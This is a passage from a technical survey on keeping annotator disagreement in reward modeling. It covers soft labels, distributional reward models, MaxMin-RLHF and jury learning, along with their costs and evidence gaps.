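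The change would help only if the annotator's probabilities matched real vote shares, and Bradley–Terry reward models have been bad at spotting contested pairs. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes how to train a language-model judge to output the share directly, even when each pair has a single label. The judge outputs a probability $p$, and its reward falls as the squared error $(p-y)^2$ grows, where $y$ is 1 if the annotator chose the first response and 0 otherwise. If 70% of people would choose that response, outputting 0.7 gives an average error of 0.21 and outputting 1 gives 0.30, so the judge earns more reward on average for the true share.

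When pairs have several votes, *VPO* (2024) converts the counts into a target for DPO with a Bayesian estimate. Assuming that all shares are equally likely beforehand, the estimate is

$$q = \frac{v_1 + 1}{v_1 + v_2 + 2},$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the votes for the two responses. A 2–1 vote gives 60% and a 20–10 vote gives 66%, so the target stays closer to even when the evidence is weak.

Most datasets have few votes per item. According to *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), preference datasets typically have about three annotators per item. If 70% of people prefer one response, three annotators will all agree 37% of the time, making the raw vote share 100% or 0%. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found that training on individual votes beat training on their average when each image had few votes, but the two methods did equally well with full vote distributions.

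Soft labels also don't guarantee that a model learns where people disagree. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested them on Arabic comments labeled for sexism. The models were only slightly better than a simple word-count method at ranking contested comments above unanimous ones (ROC AUC was 0.01 to 0.08 higher). For toxicity ratings, Ali and colleagues got most of the benefit of keeping every rating just by averaging the ratings.

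A vote share also can't separate slips from sincere dissent, so soft labels avoid erasing disagreement only by preserving errors too.

### A range of scores for each response

Distributional reward models replace the single score of a response with a distribution of scores. In the simplest kind, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed among others, each response has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and

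$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread can reveal that something missing from the data, such as who is labeling, affects the choice. A developer can then favor responses that score acceptably even at the low end of their range.

Comparisons alone don't determine the spread. A difference in means of 0.52 with a combined spread of 1 gives a 70% preference, and so does a difference of 5.2 with a spread of 10. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds coarse quality labels to set the scale.

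A single normal curve also has only one peak, so it fits mild variation better than a population split into two groups. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a model that can predict distributions with several peaks. Its predictions had multiple peaks more often on examples where repeated human ratings were more divided, and they matched the distribution of ratings better than single scores did.

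These models still don't record who holds which view, as *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out. Suppose 30% of people want bluntness about a death and 30% want it about a divorce. The score distributions are the same whether or not these are the same people. If they are, an always-gentle model fails 30% of users both times. If the two preferences are unrelated, it fails 51% of users at least once but only 9% both times.

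### Protecting the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) learned a separate reward model for each group. They only needed to know which labels came from the same person and did not have to know the groups in advance.

1. The method starts with a chosen number of reward models and assigns each person to the one that makes that person's labels most probable.
2. Each reward model retrains on the labels of the people assigned to it. These two steps repeat until the assignments settle.
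3. The language model trains to raise the reward of whichever group currently fares worst.

The last step aims at

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi$ is the language model, $r_u$ is the reward model of group $u$, and the last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_0$.

They first showed that a single reward model can fail a minority. When two groups with opposing preferences were equally large, the model predicted one group's labels with 67% accuracy and the other's with 70%. When one group was ten times larger, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

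MaxMin-RLHF was fairer in tests on three pairs of groups. Its most striking result was a 60% win rate against the starting model for one group, compared with 45% using a single reward model trained on a ten-to-one mix of the two groups' data. That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because MaxMin-RLHF was trained on equal amounts of data from both groups. Against a single reward model trained on the same even mix, it still did better for all six groups, by 0.8 to 8 points. But GPT-4 both simulated the users and judged the responses, and there were only 50 test prompts.

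Those simulated users fell into two distinct clusters, and the method sorted all of them correctly within four rounds. Real annotators are unlikely to divide so neatly. The rule also ignores group size, so three people with a shared bad habit could get as much protection as everyone else combined. *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing competing groups makes training unstable, and that training several reward models is expensive.

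### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) lets a developer explicitly choose whose judgment counts. Its model uses the text of a new comment, along with each annotator's past ratings and traits such as gender, race and politics, to predict how that annotator would rate it. The developer then specifies a jury, for example six women and six men.

The system draws many juries $J_k$ that fit the description, predicts each juror's rating $\hat{y}_j(x)$ of comment $x$, and returns

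$$\text{verdict}(x) = \operatorname{median}_k \left( \frac{1}{12} \sum_{j \in J_k} \hat{y}_j(x) \right).$$

On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, the average error in predicting individual jurors' ratings was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels. When 18 online community moderators designed their own juries, the verdict changed on 14% of comments. The share of non-White members in their juries was 2.9 times that in the original dataset.

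A jury doesn't protect a minority by default. If a developer drew 12 jurors at random from the 100 people in the grief example, a majority would prefer the gentle response about 90% of the time, so the median verdict would be gentle. The 30 people who want bluntness would prevail only if the developer gave them most of the seats, and the developer would have to make that choice openly.

### Costs and the missing comparison

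Personalized methods need repeated labels from identifiable people, and few datasets have them. Xu, Wei and colleagues found only 38 Chatbot Arena users with at least 25 usable training comparisons. People who vote that often may not resemble ordinary users.

Keeping such records creates privacy risks. Gârbacea notes that preferences about style and content can reveal political views, health problems or sexual orientation, even if nobody asks about them. A detailed profile could also help a system manipulate its user or shelter them from opposing views. With jury learning, developers must collect sensitive traits from the start if they want to choose jurors by them. MaxMin-RLHF doesn't require those traits, but someone must still decide how many groups to look for.

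When a system can identify who is asking, it can give each person the response they prefer. Otherwise, the disagreement may be lost at the last step. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a pipeline that learns a separate reward model for each annotator and then combines them with a voting rule, which must still choose one winner. A majority rule would give the grieving user a gentle response, just as relabeling would.

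| Method | What it keeps | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| PerSPL | Each person's preferences | Other personalized reward models |
| Probe labels | The common preference of one population | Training on 500 to 50,000 original labels |
| Soft labels | Vote shares | Training on hard labels |
| Distributional reward models | The spread of scores | Single scores or simpler distributions |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Differences between groups | One reward model for everyone |
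| Jury learning | Each annotator's ratings | One classifier for everyone |

None of these studies compared its method with a self-trained model that beats the full-label baseline, such as those of Afzali and colleagues. Xu, Wei and colleagues deliberately left out the self-training methods of He, Kim and their colleagues because those methods learn one preference for the whole population. Xu, Wei and colleagues also tested only reward models, not language models trained with them. The probe models are self-trained, but they usually performed worse than models trained on the full set of labels.

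We therefore don't know how much of self-training's advantage would remain if the labels kept people's disagreements. The soft-label version of confidence weighting would be an easy first test, since it needs no new annotations and changes only the loss.
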